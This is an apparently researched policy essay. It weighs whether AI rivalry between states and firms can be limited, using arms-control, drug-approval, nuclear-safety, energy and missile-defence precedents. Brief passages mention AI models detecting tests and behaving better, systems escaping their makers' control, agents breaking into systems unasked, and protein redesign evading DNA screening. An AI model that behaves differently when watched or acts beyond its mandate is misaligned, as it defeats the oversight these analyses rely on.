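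The classification also leaves room for judgement. Chemical and biological weapons (since 1953) get the same scores in Vaynman and Volpe's table. Both are hard to tell from civilian products, and both have few military uses but many related civilian technologies. Yet Vaynman and Volpe put biological weapons in the dead zone and chemical weapons, which have a treaty with intrusive inspections, among the technologies with low integration. If both were in the dead zone, two of its six cases would have agreements, one of them thoroughly verified. Arms control in the dead zone may therefore be more feasible than the name suggests.

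### Treaties that nobody signed

Studying only signed treaties leads to too much optimism about arms control, because states tend to sign when cheating is easy to detect and they can do without the banned weapon. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, so the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention took away nothing it still wanted. Sceptics argue that rivals hostile enough to need an agreement will never accept one that restrains them in anything important. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty is evidence against that, though the Soviet leadership wanted better relations by then.

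Counting only signed treaties can also understate how much rivals restrain themselves, because they sometimes hold back without one in force. Both superpowers kept to the launcher freeze after it expired in 1977.

Vaynman and Volpe reduce this selection problem by including technologies that states never limited, such as motor vehicles and cyber weapons. But they leave out technologies that only support or improve other weapons, such as microprocessors and communications. No treaty has limited these either, and Vaynman and Volpe concede that states may have had little to gain from trying. They describe AI as an enabling technology for many other capabilities, which makes it somewhat like the technologies they left out. Their pessimistic forecast for AI therefore extrapolates from weapons to something that is only partly a weapon. States might also have much more to gain from limiting a dangerous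 AI system than from limiting microprocessors.

### Whether AI can be counted

Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the dead zone. They argue that military AI systems will look like civilian ones and that any signs of their purpose will be hidden in the code. To find those signs, inspectors would need access to the inner workings of systems that are spreading through both the armed forces and the economy, which few states would allow.

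Governments could regulate how weapons are used instead of who possesses them. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but not their manufacture. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth of CNAS similarly argue that a ban on all military AI is probably infeasible, because the technology is so widely available, but that states could prohibit particular uses. In the historical cases they examine, states have so far kept to the ban on lasers designed to blind people, but attempts to restrain submarine warfare and the bombing of cities failed.

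Rules on behaviour have a serious weakness when the hazard is shared because, as Vaynman and Volpe admit, other states can respond to a violation only after the damage is done. That may be tolerable for a laser, but much less so for an AI system that could shut down hospitals in several countries or escape its makers' control. Some uses also cannot be detected until it is too late. The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use in Nuclear Arsenals* (November 2026) relayed a report that the three countries were discussing a mutual commitment to restrict AI in their nuclear arsenals. Such a promise could be valuable, but satellites cannot show whether software or an officer is making a decision inside a command bunker.

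The arms-control analogy is weakest where limits depend on counting weapons. Anyone who steals a trained model can run it on as many suitable machines as they have, whereas a navy could not quickly copy a battleship. An inspector who watched a developer delete a model could not be sure that no copy survived elsewhere. Rendall and colleagues add that measurements of what AI systems can do are imprecise and often wrong, so two governments that examined the same system might disagree about whether it broke the rules. Moreover, private companies develop the most capable models, so a government that signed a treaty would be promising restraint on behalf of firms whose work it may not fully understand.

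Supporters of the analogy reply that rivals can count each other's hardware even if they can't count software. Developers train frontier models on large clusters of specialised chips, which fill big buildings and use a lot of electricity. A cluster of that size is more like a battleship than a vial of anthrax because it takes a long time to build and is hard to hide. This is why Brundage and Werner want to track computing power. If they are right, rivals could check a limit on the largest clusters with much less access to each other's secrets than a limit on software would require.

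This reply is persuasive about the size of a country's AI effort but less so about its purpose. In 1972, satellites could count launchers but not the warheads on them, and the superpowers added warheads. Under a cap on chips, rivals would probably put more effort into algorithms that get more out of each chip, and a large cluster permitted for drug discovery could still train a model for attacks on computer networks. A cap low enough to prevent that would also slow drug discovery, so rivals who wanted to keep competing in medicine would need some way to see what the chips were being used for.

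## Medicine and energy: whether civil competition can run behind safety rules

Several dangerous industries already compete within limits. Drug makers race each other to market but must first prove that their drugs work, nuclear operators inspect one another's plants, and chemical firms sell substances that an army could use as weapons. These arrangements have lasted for decades, so they give better evidence than a model about whether rivals will accept a limit and keep competing.

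### The same trials for everyone

In 1937 an American company dissolved an antibacterial drug in a poisonous solvent and sold the mixture without testing it, killing more than 100 people. The law did not require any tests. In 1938 Congress began requiring companies to show that new drugs were safe. In 1962, after thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States, Congress also required companies to show that drugs worked.

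A new drug now goes through three stages of human trials before the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether to allow its sale.

| Stage | People tested | Usual length | Drugs entering this stage that win approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | Up to about 100 healthy volunteers | Several months | 14% |
| Phase 2 | Up to a few hundred patients | Several months to two years | 35% |
| Phase 3 | Several thousand patients | One to four years | 59% |

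Suppose that two companies have similar drugs and that the first to reach the market will take most of the profit. If trials are optional, a company that skips a three-year trial can start selling three years before a rival that runs one. A rule that bars untested drugs from sale removes that advantage. Both companies still lose by waiting, because a profit that arrives three years late is worth about 26 per cent less if investors expect a return of 10.5 per cent a year. But neither falls behind the other, which is why Gan's common rule slows AI companies so much more effectively than one company's restraint.

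Companies still compete on everything the rule leaves open. They usually patent a drug before its trials begin, and the patent runs for 20 years from filing, so they hurry to find candidates, recruit patients and finish the trials. *Estimated Research and Development Investment Needed to Bring a New Medicine* (2020) put the median cost of a new drug at about $1 billion, including the cost of failures and of capital. That figure is rough, because the researchers found spending data for only 63 of the 355 drugs that the FDA approved between 2009 and 2018, and the journal published two corrections in 2022. Still, 355 approvals in ten years suggest that companies will keep competing under safety rules that are very expensive to meet if the potential reward is large enough.

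The usual objection to requiring approval is that it also keeps useful drugs from patients. If a drug would save 10,000 lives a year, a one-year delay means 10,000 preventable deaths, and nobody can identify the people who would have been saved. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the 1962 law had more than halved the flow of new drugs and that patients had lost more than they gained. It is hard to know how much of the fall the law caused, or how many of the missing drugs would have worked. About four in ten drugs that reach phase 3 never win approval, so a company that skipped phase 3 would often be selling something useless or harmful.

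Regulators have partly answered the objection by approving some drugs faster. Of the 355 drugs, 234 used at least one expedited route. But a drug approved this way may later prove ineffective. In 2011 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug against premature birth, and withdrew the approval only in 2023, after a larger trial had found no benefit.

A similar approval requirement for AI would remove the reward for skipping tests, but differences between drugs and AI would weaken it. A drug trial that goes wrong harms the people in it, whereas a dangerous AI system might harm outsiders during the test. American companies must also apply to the FDA before they give a new drug to the first volunteer, which is a partial precedent for checking an AI model before its developer uses it internally. Some AI models can also detect that they are being tested and behave better, which a drug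 cannot do.

Each country also decides for itself which medicines can be sold there. In August 2020 Russia approved a Covid-19 vaccine, Sputnik V, before phase 3 trials, and presented it as the first in the world. That approval did not allow the vaccine to be sold in the United States, so American companies had little reason to skip their own trials. A state that wanted AI for military advantage, however, would not need access to another country's market.

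### Peaceful use in return for inspection

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, ties international cooperation on civil nuclear energy to limits on weapons. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their civil programmes. In return, Article IV recognises their right to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and commits other members to help them. The preamble bases this bargain on a shared hazard, "the devastation that would be visited upon all mankind by a nuclear war" (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*).

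The inspections, called safeguards, work like an audit. Each state declares its nuclear material, and inspectors check the quantities and use seals and cameras to make sure none is removed. NTI's *Understanding the text of the treaty* explains that the duty to accept safeguards covers all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium, as enough for a state to make a bomb. It aims to detect the loss of that much unused, weapon-ready material within a month. Safeguards must also not obstruct civil industry, and Arms Control Association's *The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy* quotes the requirement that they avoid "hampering the economic or technological development" of members.

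Most states give up very little by keeping to this bargain. A typical power reactor runs on uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent, while a bomb normally needs about 90 per cent, so a country can have nuclear power without weapons material. But the same centrifuges can make both, and enriching uranium to 4 per cent takes about three quarters of the work needed to reach 90 per cent. A state with a large civil enrichment plant therefore has most of what it needs to make weapons-grade uranium, even if it has obeyed every rule.

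Pandey (2026), in *Will the 2026 NPT Rev Con Resolve the 'Inalienable Right to Nuclear Energy' Dilemma?*, notes that Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) neither recognises a right to enrich uranium nor forbids it. Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna, in *The Priorities for 2026 NPT Review Conference (4)* (2026), claims a right to "a full national nuclear fuel cycle", which includes enrichment. An AI agreement could lead to the same dispute if it promised everyone the peaceful use of AI without saying whether that included training very capable general models.

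Safeguards have failed too. Before 1991 Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while inspectors checked the material it had declared. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. But President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and only nine have them today. Alliances and the cost of a bomb also discouraged many countries from building one, so the treaty is only part of the reason.

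The main weakness of the comparison for the United States and China is that the NPT lets five states keep their weapons. The same bargain in AI would give other countries access to medical and scientific models if they did not develop frontier models themselves. That could help keep a third party from catching up, the problem that weakened New START, but it would not restrain the two leading countries.

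### Operators who inspect one another

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)* (Wallace, 2011) reports that utilities then cancelled 100 planned plants, although most of those utilities had nothing to do with the accident. By the end of that year, the industry had set up INPO to inspect every nuclear power station in the country.

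The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends teams that include staff from other utilities to review each plant, according to its *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007). The teams compare the plant with standards that are often stricter than the law and score it. INPO keeps the report confidential but lets the industry's mutual insurer read it. A utility that ignored the findings could lose its membership and then struggle to get insurance, though by 2007 INPO had never needed to suspend a member. The chief executives meet privately once a year and see all their plants ranked from best to worst, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the transformation of commercial nuclear power*. Claims Journal (2010) credits the system's success to these private reviews and the executives' involvement more than to fines or public embarrassment.

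The utilities still compete. After American states began opening their electricity markets, the companies agreed to keep telling each other about accidents and equipment failures, but not about their costs or sales plans. They also promised not to use what they learned through INPO for commercial advantage.

In the early 1980s a typical nuclear plant produced 63 per cent of its maximum output and shut down automatically six times a year. By 2007 the median plant produced over 91 per cent and most had no automatic shutdowns. These figures come from INPO itself. Government regulation and ordinary experience must also have contributed to the improvement. The peer reviews did not prevent a bad lapse at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where inspectors found in 2002 that acid had eaten most of the way through the reactor vessel's lid at one spot.

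Utilities accepted all this because they believed that another accident anywhere would ruin them all, which is why Rees called the main book on the subject *Hostages of Each Other*. The blogger Devanney adds that American law makes reactor owners share the cost of a major accident, so each one in effect insures the others, and a careless owner is a financial burden on the rest even if it never has a disaster.

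That solidarity may not last as new competitors enter the industry. In April 2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reported that several reactor start-ups were reluctant to join INPO. Of nine companies in a government pilot programme for advanced reactors, only one belonged to INPO's programme for suppliers. An adviser to another, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit. Meanwhile, the government regulator was planning fewer inspections, partly because its chairman regarded the industry's own safety culture as very strong.

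AI companies could quite easily copy the peer reviews and the confidential sharing of accident reports, but giving them the same motive would be harder. They do not share the cost of each other's accidents, and a company might expect a rival's accident to bring it customers rather than close the whole industry. A compulsory insurance pool would give them more reason to inspect one another but, like Tan's deposits, it could not cover a global catastrophe.

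### Banning a purpose

Chemical weapons are a clear example of the dual-use problem, since armies have used ordinary industrial chemicals to kill. Chlorine disinfects water, but Germany released about 160 tonnes of it at Ypres in 1915, according to EUISS's *The evolution of chemical weapon use since 1990*.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, covers chemicals with both civil and military uses through its general-purpose criterion. *What is a Chemical Weapon?*, from the OPCW, which enforces the convention, explains that any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless somebody makes or holds it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or research. The type and quantity must also fit that purpose. A factory may therefore hold tonnes of chlorine for water treatment, but a small laboratory that stored tonnes of a nerve-agent ingredient would have to justify the quantity.

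Because the ban depends on a chemical's purpose, it also covers chemicals not yet invented, as The Trench's *What is a CW* stresses. When attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury in 2018, the substance was not on the convention's lists, but using it as a weapon was already illegal. Members added Novichoks to the lists the following year.

States declare the plants that make, process or use the listed chemicals, and inspectors visit them to check the declarations. The OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* stresses that these routine visits are cooperative and not investigations. A member that suspects cheating can also demand an inspection anywhere in another member's territory at very short notice, and the other member may not refuse. No member demanded one in the convention's first 25 years.

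The Biological Weapons Convention also defines what it bans by purpose, and the Soviet Union still violated it, so the wording alone is not enough. Inspection does not always prevent violations either. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and OPCW investigators later concluded that its forces had attacked people with chlorine and sarin after it joined.

An AI agreement could likewise forbid anyone to build or use a system for designing biological weapons, while leaving pharmaceutical companies free to use the same kind of system for medicines. This would suit hazards that come from misuse, but it would do nothing about a system that escapes its makers' control, because nobody intends that to happen. For accidents, governments would need something closer to drug approval, which tests a product whatever its maker intends. Purpose is also harder to see in AI than in chemistry.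 An inspector can compare the amount of a chemical a factory holds with the amount it needs, but the same copy of a model can help design both a vaccine and a weapon.

### What civil competition in AI consists of

Governments are already spending heavily on civil AI. In November 2025 the White House launched the Genesis Mission, which Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, describes as an effort led by the Department of Energy to double American scientific productivity within a decade. The following month 24 organizations signed up, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations*. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, which compete to build the most advanced AI models.

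The Department of Energy selected its first 278 projects in July 2026, most of them at universities. In October it gave $159 million to 12 larger projects, according to its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). These include a search for enzymes, a way to extract rare-earth metals, and a digital replica of SPARC, an experimental fusion machine that Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building. ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* also mentions earlier awards to GridFM 2.0, backed by the department's electricity office, and Prometheus, backed by its nuclear energy office.

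These are mostly plans rather than discoveries, and their funding is disputed. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that federal agencies have committed over $5 billion and companies have committed $2.5 billion in computing, models and other help. But both chambers of Congress rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office. Darío Gil, who runs the mission, has denied reports that his office is diverting money from other research.

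China has similar ambitions. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 put scientific research first among the fields AI was meant to change. An energy plan that September called for at least five specialised large models to be in serious use by 2027 in power grids, electricity generation, coal, and oil and gas.

The most advanced results in medicine are in clinical trials. Insilico Medicine used AI to pick the biological target and design the molecule for rentosertib, a drug for a fatal scarring of the lungs. In a trial of 71 patients in China, published in June 2025, the 18 patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity over 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20. With so few patients on that dose, a larger trial could easily produce a different result. In December 2025 Takeda announced that zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill discovered with the help of physics-based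 simulation, had succeeded in phase 3. Recursion, another company that relies on AI, dropped its drug REC-994 in May 2025 after longer follow-up failed to confirm early signs of benefit.

Jayatunga and colleagues (2024), in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, found that 21 of the 24 AI-discovered drugs that had completed phase 1 were successful, a much higher rate than usual. In phase 2, 4 of 10 were successful, which is about normal. AI may therefore be better at finding molecules that people can tolerate than at finding ones that cure them, though ten drugs are too few to be sure.

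Rivalry in medicine does little harm to the losers, because a company that falls behind can buy from the one ahead. In June 2025, for example, the British company AstraZeneca agreed to pay China's CSPC $110 million upfront for research that uses AI to find new drugs.

### Whether medicine needs the frontier

If cures depend on ever more capable general models, limiting those models would also limit medicine. Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, two physicists at the Future of Life Institute, say that cures mostly do not depend on them. They want developers to build "tool AI", systems that people can control and that serve specific goals. Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025) attributes the danger to systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy. Under his proposal, a system with only one or two of these would face much lighter rules.

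Their best example is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. It has done so for about 200 million proteins and won two of its makers a share of a Nobel Prize, but it cannot write an email or run a company. Outside estimates suggest that training its second version took less than a thousandth of the computing used for GPT-4, the general model OpenAI released in 2023. Much of the Genesis work is also specialised. The Vanguard USA's *DOE funds 12 Genesis Mission Phase II projects with $159M* describes chemical models that propose molecules to capture rare-earth metals. It also describes fast approximations of slow physics simulations, so that operators of the SPARC fusion machine can plan the next pulse in time.

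However, prediction is only one part of research. Scientists also read papers, write software, plan experiments and decide what to try next, and general models can do part of each task. Google's AI co-scientist, which runs on its general Gemini models, took two days to propose an explanation of how certain genetic elements spread among bacteria. A team at Imperial College London had taken years to reach the same explanation and had not yet published it, although its earlier papers contained some clues. PYMNTS's *24 Companies Join US Genesis Mission to Harness AI for Science* reports that Google is offering the co-scientist to scientists at all 17 of the US Department of Energy's national laboratories. OpenAI told FedScoop that it wants more researchers at the laboratories to use frontier models.

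General and specialised systems also increasingly work together, with a general model choosing which specialised tool to run and interpreting the result. This weakens Tegmark and Aguirre's claim that science can do without generality, but it does not show that science needs the newest general model. One of the models that Genesis will use comes from Reflection AI. A speaker quoted in Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026) explains the choice by saying that scientists need full access to a model to understand and customise it. For that purpose, an open model somewhat behind the frontier may be more useful than a closed frontier model.

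Clinical trials also limit how much medicine would lose from a delay in frontier AI. AI can shorten the search for a molecule, but patients still have to take the drug for months or years before anyone knows whether it works. A safety rule that held back new general models for a year would delay the drugs that depended on them by about a year at most, and would not delay drugs already in trials. The loss would be much larger if the next models could predict which drugs will fail. About 86 per cent of drugs that enter phase 1 fail, and a model that halved that figure would greatly benefit patients, but no published trial record yet suggests that a model can do so.

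The tool-AI position has a different weakness, because narrow systems can also be dangerous. In 2022 researchers at a small American drug company showed that software for designing medicines could also propose thousands of highly toxic molecules. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft reported that AI could redesign harmful proteins so that the screening software used by sellers of synthetic DNA often missed them. The team worked with the sellers on a fix before publishing, and the updated software caught most but not all of the redesigned proteins. A limit based only on generality would not have covered either system.

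Developers can sometimes keep a dangerous capability out of a model. The makers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA from across the tree of life, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. The model does poorly on tasks involving those viruses but remains useful for much other biology, so most users lose little, though scientists working on antiviral drugs lose more. However, anyone can download Evo 2, and outside researchers have shown that further training can restore some of the missing capability.

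A related worry is that general models could help people with little training make biological or other weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic could not rule this out for Claude Opus 4, so in May 2025 it released the model under its third level of safeguards. It applied the same level to Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. OpenAI has treated its leading models as "High" risk in biology since July 2025, including GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. Under its rules, "High" means that a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

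These ratings are precautions and do not show that the models have this effect. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a study in which 153 novices attempted a set of laboratory tasks, some with language models and others with only the internet. Very few in either group finished the core tasks, and the difference between the groups was not significant. Newer models may help more. The developers have kept selling their models to biologists, with filters that block the most dangerous requests. These filters roughly apply the general-purpose criterion, but they work only when a request reveals the user's purpose.

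### Electricity for the race

Energy is a harder case than medicine because it is also an input to the AI race. Unlike a new cancer drug, a new power station can help developers train larger models.

In *Energy and AI*, the International Energy Agency (2025) estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5 per cent of the world's consumption, and expected this to more than double by 2030. The largest new AI sites need about a gigawatt each, roughly the output of a big nuclear reactor. Chips are so expensive that electricity is a fairly small part of such a site's cost. Developers therefore care less about the price of electricity than about how soon they can get it, since they cannot use billions of dollars' worth of chips without a grid connection.

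AI companies are therefore paying for some of the energy projects that governments count as civil. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy power for 20 years from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which its owner is restarting. Google has agreed to buy 200 megawatts from the first commercial plant of Commonwealth Fusion Systems, the company that will use AI to run SPARC. That plant is not due until the early 2030s, so it will not affect the race soon. Better grid software could matter earlier. In April 2025 Google and PJM, which runs the grid serving the world's largest cluster of data centres, in Virginia, announced plans to use AI to speed up decisions on connecting new power plants.

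China is in a stronger position on electricity supply. In 2024 it added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity, compared with about 50 in the United States, although much of China's total was solar, which produces far less over a year than it would at full capacity. If chips became plentiful in both countries, that difference would let China expand its data centres more easily.

An agreement that left energy entirely open would let both countries expand the electricity supply that the AI race depends on. If either country later broke out of the agreement, the extra computing this supply powered could help it advance faster. Limiting electricity itself would make no sense, because hospitals, homes and factories need it too. Governments could instead leave power stations alone and set conditions on the largest grid connections for data centres. A utility has to know about a gigawatt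 connection years before it switches on the supply, and it could withhold power until the data centre's owner accepted the agreed checks.

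## Defence: whether protective uses can be told apart from dangerous ones

A country that buys tanks to repel an invasion can also use them to start one, so its neighbour has to guess what it intends. In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that the risk of arms races and war then depends on whether attacking is easier than defending, and on whether weapons that protect a country can be told apart from those that threaten its neighbours.

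Suppose two rivals respond to each other's military spending, and each can offset a dollar of the other's new forces with 50 cents of its own. If one spends an extra $100 million, its rival adds $50 million, the first responds with $25 million, and the total increase never passes $200 million. If each needs $1.50 to offset a dollar, the same $100 million leads to replies of $150 million and then $225 million, and the spending keeps growing. Attackers also have the advantage when striking first works better than waiting, which makes any crisis more dangerous.

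Jervis combined his two conditions into four possible worlds.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive weapons look alike** | Most dangerous: a country can protect itself only by threatening others, and each side is tempted to strike first | Arms still alarm rivals, but moderate forces can keep both sides safe |
| **They look different** | Peaceful countries can recognise one another and get warning of an attack, but an aggressor may still succeed | Safest: countries can protect themselves without alarming anyone |

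He thought Europe before the First World War resembled the most dangerous world, because its leaders believed that attack had a large advantage. Trench warfare later showed that they were wrong. He thought defence had been stronger for most of history, but that the armies that provided it could also attack.

Diplomats had long argued about whether anyone could tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. At disarmament talks between the wars, the Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga said it depended on which end of the weapon you were looking at. Britain's foreign secretary, Sir John Simon, replied that some cases were clear even if nobody could draw an exact line. A fortress, for example, cannot cross a border, though it can still help an aggressor. In 1936 Germany's foreign minister predicted that once Germany had fortified its western border, France could no longer march in, and the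 countries of Central Europe would have to rethink their foreign policies.

Gavin recalls in *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis* that Jervis later argued the security dilemma did not cause the Cold War. If two states want incompatible things, better ways of telling defensive weapons from offensive ones will clear up misunderstandings but will not resolve the conflict. Qi, who teaches at Peking University, sees a similar problem in military AI. In *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI’s Military Applications* (2026), Qi writes that China and the United States each hope to use the technology to change the situation in their own favour, rather than merely keep what they have.

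### Missile defence

Nobody can reliably stop a large nuclear attack, so nuclear states try to deter one with a second strike, the ability to retaliate after being attacked. A weapon that protects one country's cities can therefore threaten its rival, because it weakens the retaliation that the rival relies on for its safety.

A missile shield too small to stop a full attack can still protect a country that strikes first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has 300 warheads and its rival has a shield that can stop 40. If the country fires all its warheads, 260 get through, so the shield is almost useless. But if the rival strikes first and destroys 270, the shield can stop the 30 that remain.

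China and Russia made this argument about Golden Dome, Trump's planned missile shield, in a joint statement in May 2025. According to Liang (2025), in *China, Russia Sharpen ‘Golden Dome’ Missile Defense Critique*, they accused the United States of preparing to destroy most of their nuclear forces with precise conventional weapons, alone or combined with nuclear ones, and then intercept a "radically weakened retaliatory strike". Twelve days later, Trump said the system would include interceptors in space, cost $175 billion and take three years.

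The Congressional Budget Office estimated that space-based interceptors designed to stop just one or two North Korean missiles would cost between $161 billion and $542 billion over 20 years. Senator Angus King told officials that such interceptors would be uneconomical against hundreds or thousands of Chinese or Russian missiles. His objection does little to reassure China, which worries about the few missiles it would have left after an American attack. Those might be about as many as North Korea has in total, so a shield built against North Korea could also work against them.

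CSIS's *Golden Dome for America* quotes a Chinese analyst, Guo, who sees Golden Dome as part of an American effort to disable missiles before launch. Another CSIS article, *Does the Golden Dome Create Strategic Instability or an Opportunity*, replies that any weapon can serve attack or defence, depending mainly on how it is used. It recommends that governments explain their intentions, preferably in talks on strategic stability. But a country cannot observe how a weapon will be used in the future, and a later president might have different intentions.

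China and Russia repeated their complaint about Golden Dome in May 2026, days after Trump and Xi had met, Wang reports in *China and Russia warn US Golden Dome poses ‘clear threat’ to stability*. The Standard's *Russia and China scold the United States over Golden Dome plans* reports that they also called Washington irresponsible for not working on a replacement for New START.

### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

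Submarines that carry nuclear missiles are the hardest second-strike force to destroy, because an attacker has to find them first. Jervis thought they came close to solving the security dilemma, because their missiles were then too inaccurate to hit many military targets and one side's missile submarines did not threaten the other's. A peaceful state could show its intentions by giving up research on how to hunt them. But navies also hunt submarines to protect merchant ships, so a navy that gave up the research might become less able to keep supplies moving in a war.

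AI that tracks submarines has the same two uses. On land, software that finds North Korea's mobile launchers in satellite images could probably help find China's. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), warn that AI could make it much easier to locate submarines and missiles, and that autonomous weapons could attack them or their command systems very quickly. Every nuclear power would then have to assume that it might lose its weapons in a surprise attack. Qi calls this a "use it or lose it" dilemma for the weaker side.

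*Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* (Sanchez, 2026) examines the technologies that people expect to expose submarines. Only one of them, AI analysis of sounds picked up by underwater microphones, can improve detection, and Sanchez expects the improvement to be gradual. Sanchez concludes that a serious threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades.

James Fearon, a political scientist, goes further in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He argues that even an AI far more capable than people could not guarantee a successful disarming strike. The attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at almost the same time, using thousands of pieces of equipment that had never worked together in a real attack.

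If an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of ten submarines, and the chances are independent, it has only a 60 per cent chance of destroying all ten. At 99 per cent for each, it still has about a one in ten chance of missing at least one, and a single submarine can carry enough warheads to ruin many cities. However, the chances might not be independent. A new detection method that worked on one submarine would probably work on the others, which would give the attacker a better chance of destroying all ten. The attacker would still have to trust a method it could not fully test.

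The defender could also make the task harder. Fearon mentions decoys, random movements and command systems isolated from outside networks. He also passes on a suggestion that the United States, Russia and China could each put missile submarines in their own large lakes, where enemy navies could not follow. A state that feared a perfect missile shield could try to smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's territory. Russia has already developed Poseidon, a very long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because of American missile defence and the withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. Countermeasures like these may preserve deterrence, but Fearon concedes that they create new dangers.

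Speed is a weakness in his argument. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that the United States began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020, expects to finish it in 2031 and plans to use the class until late in the century. If AI greatly accelerated research, an attacker might find a weakness long before the defender could replace its submarines. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* suggests that AI-assisted research could make a disarming strike possible by the mid-2030s.

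Sanchez's study favours Fearon, but it is better evidence about known technologies than about those a much more capable AI might invent. LawAI, a research institute, argues in a commentary that the case for racing is weaker whether or not deterrence survives. If it survives, the winner of an AI race will not rule the world, and if it does not, everyone is in danger whoever wins. This argument is slightly too simple, because a country might prefer to be the one with the advantage in a dangerous world.

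Rendall and colleagues warn that states which believe a first strike is possible might be quick to use their weapons in a crisis, even if the belief is wrong. Governments could reduce the fear of a first strike without giving up their sonar, for example by keeping submarine hunters away from the waters where a rival's missile submarines patrol. The rival could at least partly observe whether a navy was keeping to such a rule.

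### The same skill repairs and attacks

Protective and dangerous uses overlap even more closely in computer security. A vulnerability is a mistake in software that an intruder could use. Both the software's owner and the intruder have to find the mistake and confirm that it is real. The owner then writes a fix and tries to get every user to install it, while the intruder looks for someone who hasn't. An AI model that is good at finding and confirming vulnerabilities helps both.

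A developer also cannot easily keep a model from learning to find vulnerabilities. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic did not train Claude Mythos Preview on security tasks. Its ability to find vulnerabilities came from its training in programming, reasoning and autonomous work. Leaving viruses out of Evo 2's training data made little difference to most biologists, but a company that tried to make a model bad at finding flaws might also make it bad at programming, which many customers buy it for.

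In the long run this skill could favour defenders, because owners can check a program before they release it and intruders can only check it afterwards. Fearon expects any leap in cyberattack to bring a leap in cyberdefence, and does not know which will matter more. For now, though, decades of old software are still in use, and much of it contains mistakes nobody has looked for. In one test, Mythos Preview found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

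Cyberdefence, like a missile shield, can also make it safer to attack. An army that suspects intruders in its own systems will hesitate to start a complicated operation, and Fearon thinks that if both sides had this doubt, it would slightly favour peace. But if one side could close every hole in its own networks while disabling its rival's, it could attack with more confidence. The ability to disable a rival's networks is the more obvious threat, but the attacker's own defences would make that ability safe to use.

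### How restricted access works

When nobody can tell a protective tool from a dangerous one, a developer can try to limit who uses it. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview. Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Microsoft among the partners. The programmer Simon Willison supported the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026), arguing that the software industry needed time to prepare.

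In June 2026 Anthropic released two more models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, with stricter safeguards on Fable, the model for ordinary customers. OpenAI instead set different levels of access to a single model, GPT-6 Astra, which it classed in September as its first to reach "Critical" cyber capability, the highest level in its safety rules. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI limited the full cyber functions to a small group of testers and planned to widen access later.

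Both companies thus combine checks on users with filters on requests. Filters alone are not enough because a request to look for flaws in a program may read the same whether it comes from the program's owner or from a thief with a stolen copy. Checking users helps, but an approved user may be dishonest or lose control of an account. These checks also do not address the danger that an AI agent might break into systems without being asked.

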